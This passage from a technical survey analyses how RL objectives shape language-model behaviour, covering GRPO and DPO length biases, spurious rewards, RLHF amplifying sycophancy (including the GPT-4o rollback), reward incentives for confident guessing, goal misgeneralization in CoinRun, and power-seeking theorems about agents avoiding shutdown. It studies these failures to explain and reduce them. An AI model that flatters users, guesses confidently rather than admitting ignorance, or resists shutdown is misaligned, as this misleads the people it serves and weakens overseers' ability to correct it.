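GRPO divides each response's loss by the number of tokens in the response. Suppose it samples four answers to a question, of which two are correct. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, each token in the short one has a weight of −0.01 and each token in the long one has a weight of −0.001.

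Without division by length, the gradient would push every token of both wrong answers by −1. Dividing by length has the same effect as giving the 100-token answer an advantage of −0.01 and the 1,000-token answer an advantage of −0.001, so it penalises each token of the long answer less. If the two start out equally likely, the long one becomes more likely relative to the short one. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones, and a 100-token solution gains ten times as much per token as a 1,000-token one. The bias affects only questions that the model solves sometimes but not always, because otherwise every advantage is zero.

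Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, published this derivation two months after DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model whose answers grew steadily longer during training. Many researchers had taken the growth as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues argued that part of it came from the division. Their corrected loss, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO done right"), removes both the response length and the standard deviation:

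$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t} \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\mathrm{std}(R)}\, \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}) \quad\longrightarrow\quad \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t} \big(R_i - \bar R\big)\, \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

Here $G$ is the group size, $\bar R$ is the average reward and $L$ is a constant, such as the maximum length. The formulas omit clipping. With $L = 1{,}000$, every token of both wrong answers gets a push of −0.0005.

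They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. Answers grew longer with either loss while the reward was rising, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. On test problems, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was no worse. This supports the derivation, although a cleaner test would have removed only the length division.

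Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular code libraries for PPO, the older algorithm, whose written objective doesn't contain it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text block has the same length. The error predated GRPO, and anyone comparing the code with the formula could have predicted its direction.

It is harder to say how much the bias matters. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) finds that wrong answers are longer than right ones across many models, even well under the length limit, so a difference in length alone doesn't show that the bias is responsible. The relevant evidence is how lengths change during training. *R²PO* (2026) reports that over 100 steps of GRPO, wrong answers to grade-school problems lengthened from 281 to 295 tokens while correct ones stayed at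 212, but it measured this on only 100 problems. *RL in Name Only?* (2025), which derives the same bias, finds that training on both correct and wrong answers made outputs longer than training on correct answers alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect as minor in GRPO, where the pushes from correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of tokens.

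Answers can also grow long without the division. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with a loss that weights all tokens in a group equally. The model wrote over 12,000 tokens per answer on the AIME 2024 competition and got 19.5% right. A version with an explicit length penalty wrote about 6,600 tokens and got 24.7% right. As outputs grew longer, a model's most common answer was correct on more problems, but its individual answers differed from that answer more often.

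Every way of averaging the loss has side effects. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) points out that weighting tokens equally gives the group with longer answers, usually the wrong ones, more total influence on the update. Weighting responses equally avoids this but brings back the division by length. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO reduces bias but makes the gradients noisier.

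### Very easy and very hard questions

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, the standard deviation of a 0-or-1 reward is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Without clipping or length effects, and with large groups, the average update for that question is

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\big(2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}\,\big)$$

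GRPO therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the average success rate. Raising a question's success rate from 1% to 2%, or from 98% to 99%, adds 0.083 to its term in this average, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only 0.020. Liu and colleagues call this the difficulty bias. A model that could answer everything perfectly would reach the same optimum under both objectives, so the bias matters only when progress on some questions hinders progress on others. The formula gives the same extra weight to hard questions and to those the model has almost mastered, though a developer might want it only on the hard ones.

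### Length in DPO

DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens of a response, so a small change per token has a larger effect on a long response. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of ending its answer at each position, and training halves that chance. Each token that continues the answer becomes about 0.5% more likely. The probability of a 1,000-token answer relative to a 100-token answer then grows by a factor of about 93. If raters preferred the long answer, the DPO loss at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 0.69 to 0.49, although the model has learned only to stop later.

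DPO compares each response's probability with its probability under the reference model, so the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected responses both start at zero, whatever their lengths. Whether training then favours long or short responses depends on whether the preferred responses in the dataset are longer or shorter, which a developer can measure beforehand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead warns of a bias toward short responses, because long ones have lower total probability. Some variants, such as SimPO, divide the implied reward by length. According to the guide, this reduces the gaming of length but can make models worse at following instructions.

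### Rewards from a coin flip

If a coin flip decides each reward, every policy has the same expected reward, so the written objective has zero gradient and training should achieve nothing on average. In 2025, Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty reward checkers, reports that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely vanished on the newer AIME 2025 problems.

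Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when the response was sampled, and typically stops pushing once the ratio leaves the range from 0.8 to 1.2. A token that starts at 0.85 would have to reach an impossible 1.02 before the upper limit applied, so clipping never stops an upward push, but it stops a downward push at 0.68. A token that starts at 0.02 can reach either limit, and an upward push stops at 0.024. Random rewards push up and down equally often, but the clipped updates favour tokens that were already likely. Qwen2.5-Math often solves problems by writing out code-like reasoning, which works well for it, and on this account random rewards strengthened the habit. The calculation also implies that the effect should disappear when developers make only one update per batch, because the ratio is then always 1.

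The rival explanation is that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds signs of memorization in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-8B but none in Llama or OLMo.

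Prompt format may also account for some of the gain. Before any training, Liu and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.6% on MATH-500 with its standard prompt template and 69.0% with no template. This 18-point difference is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards. When an unsuitable prompt lowers a model's starting accuracy this much, almost any training that strengthens the model's usual behaviour might recover the loss.

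In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both main explanations. They prove an upper bound on the clipping correction and conclude that the correction is too weak to teach the model anything. But the bound is inversely proportional to the smallest probability of any token, so it is very loose for a real vocabulary. Their experiments are stronger evidence. They report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models too, which contamination of Qwen cannot explain. They also find that clipping lowers entropy, whereas the standard formula for entropy without clipping predicts no change under random rewards. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gains and sometimes losses. The studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings, so the question is still open.

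Shao agrees with Chen and colleagues that clipping concentrates probability on likely outputs. Whether this raises accuracy depends on the starting model. If a model answers a problem correctly 60% of the time, concentration moves its accuracy toward 100%. If it is correct 30% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, concentration moves its accuracy toward zero. Concentration also favors memorized answers, because the model is already likely to give them.

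Estimator-level predictions are the most reliable kind for identifying which quantity the code optimizes, because anyone can read the whole formula and they require no assumptions about raters or true quality. They correctly predicted the missing k1 penalty and the direction of the length bias, but they are much less reliable about a model's accuracy. For the coin flips, a better forecast would also require sampling the starting model to check whether its most frequent answer is right more often than its average answer. If so, concentration should help on those problems, though only a test newer than the model could show whether it had learned to solve them or had seen them before.

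## Sycophancy, confident guessing and overlooked minorities

Some failures would occur even if the code computed the intended objective exactly and training reached its optimum, because unwanted answers earn a higher reward than good ones. The best-known example is sycophancy, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them when it should correct them. Models may also guess confidently instead of admitting they do not know, or favour most users over a minority.

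### The covariance rule

The covariance rule, which located the turning point in overoptimization, applies to any trait, a measurable property of an answer such as whether it flatters the user. Let $w = 1/\beta$ be the weight on reward relative to the KL penalty, so that the tilted optimum is $\pi_w(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w r(y)}/Z(w)$. The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is the average reward, and therefore

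$$\frac{d\,\pi_w(y)}{dw} = \pi_w(y)\,\big[r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r]\big]$$

Answers that score above the current average gain probability, and the rest lose it. Multiplying both sides by the trait $T(y)$ and summing over all answers gives

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[T] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[T\,r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[T]\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_w}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_w}(T, r)$$

So the average of the trait changes at a rate equal to its covariance with reward under the current policy.

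If an answer either has the trait or lacks it, the covariance is $s(1-s)g$, where $s$ is the share of answers with the trait and $g$ is the gap between the two groups' average scores. When $g$ stays constant, solving the equation shows that the odds of the trait grow by a factor of $e^{g/\beta}$. Suppose 30% of the reference model's answers flatter the user, and flattery adds 0.2 to the score.

| β | Factor applied to the odds | Answers that flatter |
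|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.04 | 148 | 98% |

With a gap of 0.2, raters would choose the flattering answer only 55% of the time. As in mode collapse, a slight preference can come to dominate the trained model's behaviour.

### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

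To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 label 15,000 preference pairs on 23 features and used the labels to predict which answer raters had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. A rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a score gap of 0.24, which in the example above would raise flattery to 83% at $\beta = 0.1$. This calculation isolates the effect of one feature, because the regression holds the others constant. A forecast from the covariance rule would require the whole score gap between a model's flattering answers and its other answers, including the effect of anything else about them that raters like or dislike.

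Optimization had mixed effects on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues applied best-of-$n$ sampling to a version of Claude 1.3, using Claude 2's reward model and up to 32 answers. This made the model less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. The same kind of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's own reinforcement learning. The two experiments started from different models, and the covariance depends on which answers a model gives, so one reward model can increase sycophancy in one policy and reduce it in another. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning.

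Agreeing with a user is often correct. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement in three preference datasets.

| Dataset | Raters chose the more agreeable answer | Raters chose the less agreeable answer | Win rate of the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
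| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

They call the preference for agreement weak, but a 59% win rate corresponds to a score gap of about 0.36, which at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by more than 30. More reassuringly, the preference was often strongest where the user was right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while the raters for Community Alignment, who came from five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Developers can therefore reduce the problem through their choice of raters and instructions.

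### When optimization amplifies agreement

The fullest theory came after the observations. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the tilted optimum agrees with a false claim more often than the reference model does if and only if the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher among the reference model's agreeing answers than among its corrections. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one used here.) Under a very strong KL penalty, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average scores, but with a weaker penalty the highest scores matter most.

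One of their counterexamples shows the difference. In it, every agreeing answer scores 1, 99% of corrections score 0, and the other 1% of corrections, which are excellent, score 2. The reference model agrees 30% of the time.

| β | Answers that agree |
|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.2% |

Agreement scores 1 on average and correction scores 0.02, so a developer who compared only these averages would expect more sycophancy at every $\beta$. The reverse can also happen if a few flattering answers score extremely well.

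Shapira and colleagues then trace the gap in average scores to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model fits, the gap equals the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction. Agreement can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average score. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 5% are absurd and win once in 10,000 comparisons. Agreement wins 57% of comparisons overall, but its average score is 0.08 lower. Yet at $\beta = 0.5$ the tilted optimum more than doubles the odds of agreement, because it stops giving the absurd answers and gives more of the other agreeing answers. At realistic penalty strengths, comparing averages can thus mislead in both directions. Developers should use the exact condition, which they can compute from the same scores.

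Shapira and colleagues instructed models to write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each of several thousand prompts containing a user's mistaken belief or challenge. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers then picked the best of $n$ answers from another model, sycophancy rose with $n$ on those prompts and fell on the rest. Much of this result follows from the theory, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. The experiment also showed that a gap measured on instructed answers carries over to answers a different model wrote without those instructions. But the two sets of instructions may have produced different styles, so part of the gap could reflect tone.

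Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false claim. In the flattery example, the penalty would be 0.2, and flattery would return to 30%. This prevents an increase but leaves the original sycophancy in place, and it requires a reliable detector of agreement. They did not test this remedy. They also suggest that feedback from rules or AI models could avoid raters' biases, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that AI judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a judge that emphasized them. Inappropriate agreement was 3 points higher than with a judge that played them down.

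### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began to withdraw the update on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

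The covariance rule explains how changes that look harmless separately can increase flattery when combined. When developers add rewards together, the covariances add too. In an invented example, the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.1 lower than others, and each of three changes adds 0.05 to the relative score of flattering answers. With any one change, flattering answers still score 0.05 lower, so training reduces flattery. With all three, they score 0.05 higher, so training increases it. This pattern matches OpenAI's account, in which each change had looked beneficial individually.

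OpenAI could have applied the rule beforehand. The formula for the tilted optimum was well known, and Sharma and colleagues had published their results in 2023. OpenAI would have needed to run the same check as in *CriticHack* on the new combined reward, using a sample of the starting model's answers with the sycophantic ones labelled. It lacked those labels because it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. It ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model, but these measured how much users liked the answers, which is close to what the new reward measured. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

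The check would have shown at most the direction of the change. OpenAI's account gives no score gaps, so outsiders cannot calculate the size of the increase the rule would have predicted. Some sycophancy also depends on context that the sampled prompts might not include. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points across 14 models, with no further training.

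### Why guessing is optimal

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states as fact. Some originate in pretraining. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the paper's theorem implies that a well-calibrated pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but the usual scoring discourages that answer.

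Suppose a correct answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A guess with probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of $p$, so it beats abstaining whenever $p$ is above zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used binary grading and gave no credit for abstaining.

A benchmark is not a training objective, however, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They influence training indirectly, because developers keep the models and methods that score well. The argument applies directly to verifiable-reward training when accuracy is the reward. Before this training, a model might abstain on half of a set of obscure questions and be right 10% of the time when it guesses, without being able to tell which guesses are right. Guessing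 instead of abstaining raises its expected reward by 0.1. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$, the best policy for this model guesses on 92% of the questions, and without a KL penalty it always guesses.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score of answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

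which is positive exactly when $p > t$. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested this scoring on four leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. On 4,326 factual questions, all four models abstained more often at higher thresholds, as the formula predicts. But they overestimated their own accuracy. With deductions of 3 and 9 points, every model had a negative total and would have done better by never answering.

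The new scoring also changed which methods looked worthwhile. One simple method has a model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, it reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer focused on accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty.

### Training models to abstain

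Hallucinations were well known before this argument, so it explains them after the fact. But it also predicts that rewarding abstention will reduce wrong answers, which later training experiments have tested. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), raising the reward for "I don't know" cut Qwen-3-4B's wrong answers to medical exam questions from 32.5% to 10.3%, though accuracy also fell somewhat. A smaller model, Granite-3.3-2B, went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3. A model that cannot tell its good guesses from its bad ones would behave this way, because it would compare the same average chance of being right with the threshold on every question.

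The method failed on open-ended questions because the starting model said "I don't know" too rarely for training to reinforce it. *KARL* (2026) reports that with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error, a model may instead abstain so much early in training that it never recovers, because it learns nothing from groups of responses with equal rewards. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse and calls it a "dynamical caveat" to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues. Even if the best policy under the new scoring is the right one, training does not always reach it.

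*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a more generous reward, giving the full score of 1 both for a correct answer and for an explicit expression of uncertainty. A model could earn the maximum by never answering, but after training, Qwen3-8B abstained on only 55% of questions in one factual test and 27.5% in a science test. The tilted optimum suggests that the KL penalty, rather than the reward, keeps the model answering questions it knows. Suppose a model initially abstains 5% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1. On questions it answers with 95% accuracy, abstaining raises the expected reward by only 0.05, and the optimal model abstains 8% of the time. On questions it answers with 5% accuracy, the gain is 0.95, and it nearly always abstains.

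*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain well but does not ensure that the model knows its chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues also suggest that one model could be best at every stated threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train such a model failed, apparently because varying the threshold made training too noisy. It also cites an argument that a single model lacks the capacity to do this. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme treats all errors as equally serious and has no category for a partly hedged answer.

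### One reward model for many users

Raters often disagree because they want different things, but a standard reward model gives each response a single score. If raters compare every pair of responses equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores satisfy, for every response $i$,

$$\sum_j \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_j p_{ij}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the fraction of all raters who choose $i$ over $j$, and $p_{ii}$ is one half. The left side is the same increasing function of $r_i$ for every response, so responses with higher total win rates get higher scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identify this as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how often they beat the others.

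Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. On average, A wins 60% of its comparisons, B 70% and C 20%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters prefer A. In this case the rule protects the minority, whose members like A least. But the result depends on C being included, because A would have won if raters had compared only A and B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can also gain by lying. If the majority pretended to like B least, A would come first.

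The Borda count can also hurt a minority that cares intensely about a response. Suppose 90% of users value response X 1 point more than Y, while 10% value it 20 points less. Each user chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. X wins 73% of the majority's comparisons and almost none of the minority's, so it wins 66% overall. At $\beta = 0.1$, the tilted optimum multiplies the odds of X over Y by about 700, even though users value X 1.1 points less than Y on average. A rater can at most choose Y every time, so the data cannot show how much worse X is for the minority.

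In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure this loss as distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average value to users to the average value the trained policy achieves. The lowest distortion any method can guarantee is about half of a parameter that describes how consistently users choose the response they value more. Nash learning from human feedback, which seeks a policy that no alternative would beat in a majority of comparisons, reaches this minimum. RLHF has higher distortion even without a KL constraint and exponentially higher distortion with one, and its distortion is unbounded if the compared responses are not independent samples from the same distribution.

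These are worst-case results, so they do not measure how much value real users lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested chatbots with a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The reward model detected disagreement in the data and made the chatbots less vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass safety training. But neither paper establishes that a deployed model has harmed a minority in the predicted way. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post about the rollback, that a single default personality could not suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, but it did not report which users lost out. To measure the harm, developers would have to ask people in different groups which response they prefer and how much each one matters to them.

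## Different goals that earn the same reward

Flattery and confident guessing earn high rewards on the training prompts themselves, so developers can look for them there. An objective reveals much less about situations that training leaves out. One model may earn its reward by doing the intended task and another by doing something that happens to coincide with it. Their behaviour differs only when the two come apart. The main argument against forecasting from an objective alone has three premises:

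1. The objective scores a policy only on the inputs that occur in training.
2. Many policies score equally well on those inputs.
3. Some of these policies behave differently on other inputs.

Therefore the objective does not determine how the trained model behaves on other inputs. This is an underdetermination argument, like the one in philosophy of science that several theories can fit the same evidence.

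The first premise follows from the formula. With the average over prompts written out, the RLHF objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x D(x)\, J_x(\pi)$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of training prompts equal to $x$, and $J_x$ is the reward minus the KL penalty on that prompt. If $D(x)$ is zero, the policy's answers to $x$ add nothing to the total. The KL penalty is part of $J_x$, so it does nothing directly to keep the policy near the reference model on prompts outside training.

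Taken literally, the premise applies to almost every prompt in real use, because users rarely type a prompt that appears word for word in the training data, and $D(x)$ is zero for any other prompt. But models usually behave similarly on new prompts from the same source as the training data. For example, when DPO made two chat models refuse fewer unsafe requests, refusal rates fell by similar amounts on requests held out of training. The argument therefore matters only when new inputs differ from the training data in important ways, and we cannot tell from the formula which differences those are.

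The second premise holds trivially for a policy with a separate entry for every input. With 20 unseen situations and two possible actions in each, over a million policies behave identically in training. A real network's shared parameters make many of these policies hard or impossible to reach, but experiments show that enough freedom remains for the premise to hold. Whether the third premise holds depends on which new inputs the model receives.

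The conclusion is modest, because the objective, network, data and optimizer together may still determine the behaviour. Counting the policies that fit the training data is also a poor way to predict which one training will find. Some writers argue that, since most of these policies misbehave outside the training data, training will probably produce one that misbehaves. In a 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the alignment researcher Alexander Turner quotes a rebuttal by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope that the same reasoning would imply neural networks could never generalize. For example, when a network learns to add four-digit numbers, there are roughly 20,000 possible sums, so only about one in 20,000 of the functions that fit the training examples gives the right answer to any particular new problem, yet trained networks do learn to add.

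### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left end of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin always at the right end, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still moved through the levels competently, but often ran past the coin to the right end.

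In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the intended one. According to *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024), this happens when either the training environments are too uniform or some proxy matches the goal in training but not later.

A follow-up experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps. When the coin was moved, the agent reached it in 59.1% of levels. A baseline that chose at random among three ways of moving right reached it in 55.5%, and the small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent indifferent to the coin would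 miss it. Their original agents missed it less often, so they did not ignore the coin completely.

On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" earn exactly the same reward. Anyone who knew the reward and the level design could have predicted that the agent might learn the wrong goal, but the objective gives no reason to expect one goal over the other.

Modest changes to the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues found that it became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues scattered coins over only the last 20% of each training level. The agent learned to fetch coins from anywhere in a level, even though a policy that ignored coins in the first 80% would have scored just as well in training.

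### Which goal an agent learns

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent would learn from its training. They trained agents to find coloured shapes in small mazes, in one stage or in two stages with different targets. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, each with a different training sequence, and they trained another 190 with a decoy object in some of the mazes. They then gave each agent a choice between two objects in 276 unfamiliar environments, one for every pair of 24 objects. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen.

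The 108 agents had never faced a choice between objects, so the training reward did not constrain their preferences, but these were still fairly consistent. In 89.7% of held-out pairs, a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, with crosses the most influential feature and black the least. Preferences from the first training stage persisted after the second. If the two targets shared a feature, agents learned less about the new feature.

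Brown and Young explain these patterns with a small model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. Let $\phi$ mark which features the target has, $v$ hold the value of each feature, and $L$ be the value at which training on a target stops. A stage of training then changes the values approximately as follows:

$$v \;\leftarrow\; v + (L - \phi \cdot v)\,\frac{K\phi}{\phi \cdot K\phi}$$

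The matrix $K$ describes how readily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one with another. In an invented example, $L$ is 5, the network learns shapes four times as readily as colours, and it never confuses features. An agent trains first on red crosses and then on red diamonds.

| Stage completed | Cross | Diamond | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamonds | 4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

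At the start of the second stage, a red diamond is already worth 1, so training adds only 4, and the diamond shape ends up with a value of 3.2 instead of 4. The value of crosses does not change. An agent whose latest training rewarded only red diamonds would therefore choose a blue cross over a blue diamond 69% of the time, excluding runs in which it reached neither.

The model has 57 fitted numbers, shared by all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. It successfully predicted the preferences of agents trained in two stages after being fitted only to agents trained in one. It also did better than a version that used only the latest stage, although a version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well.

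This is a strong forecast by the earlier tests, because the model gives probabilities and works for a kind of training it was not fitted to. But $K$ comes from agents already trained, so the forecast extrapolates from earlier runs and is not an objective-level prediction. The experiments used one type of image network, one algorithm and one run per training sequence. The preference for shape over colour is a known bias of such networks and may not hold for others.

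### What the power-seeking theorems prove

We might ask what most goals have in common, even without knowing which one a model has learned. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, each with a reward, and that the agent follows an exactly optimal policy. "Most" refers to all the possible ways of reassigning any given reward function's values to the states.

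Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in one of three states: shut down, in room A or in room B. The rewards are 3, 2 and 1 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six orders, so it is optimal in a third of them. With 100 rooms, it would be optimal in 1 of every 101 orders.

The general proof relies on a symmetry condition, which is that the options following one action must contain a copy of the options following the other. This means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the smaller set of options into part of the larger one. Swapping the rewards of those states turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set. Each reward function that favours the smaller set therefore has a partner that favours the larger, so at most half of them can favour the smaller set.

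Turner and colleagues define power as the average, over possible reward functions, of the best reward an agent can obtain from its position. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2, while an agent that can choose between two states has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws. Optimal policies do not always seek power. In one of the paper's examples, the action that leads to more power is optimal only a third of the time.

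Turner and colleagues caution that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that trained policies are rarely optimal. A sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that the agent is optimal. It requires only that changing some parameter, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent's decisions.

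A more serious difficulty is that the theorems give every reassignment of rewards equal weight, whereas developers choose rewards deliberately. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) shows that the results also depend heavily on how a modeller divides the world into states. If the modeller replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the example with two rooms, splitting shutdown into 100 states would make shutting down optimal in 100 of every 102 cases, although nothing important about shutdown has changed.

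Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to connect the theorems to training. They assume, as Thorstad explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that would produce optimal behaviour in training. They construct new situations in which most of those functions favour avoiding shutdown. Their approach has the same flaw as counting policies, and the CoinRun results are evidence against the assumption. If all the reward functions that fit the training levels were equally likely, the agent would have learned nothing about coins elsewhere from coins in the last fifth of a level.

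### Reward as reinforcement

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner later questioned whether trained agents pursue reward at all. The paper considers policy-gradient methods such as PPO, whose basic update for a response $y$ is proportional to $r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$. The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces what the model just did, but the model need not represent reward or pursue it.

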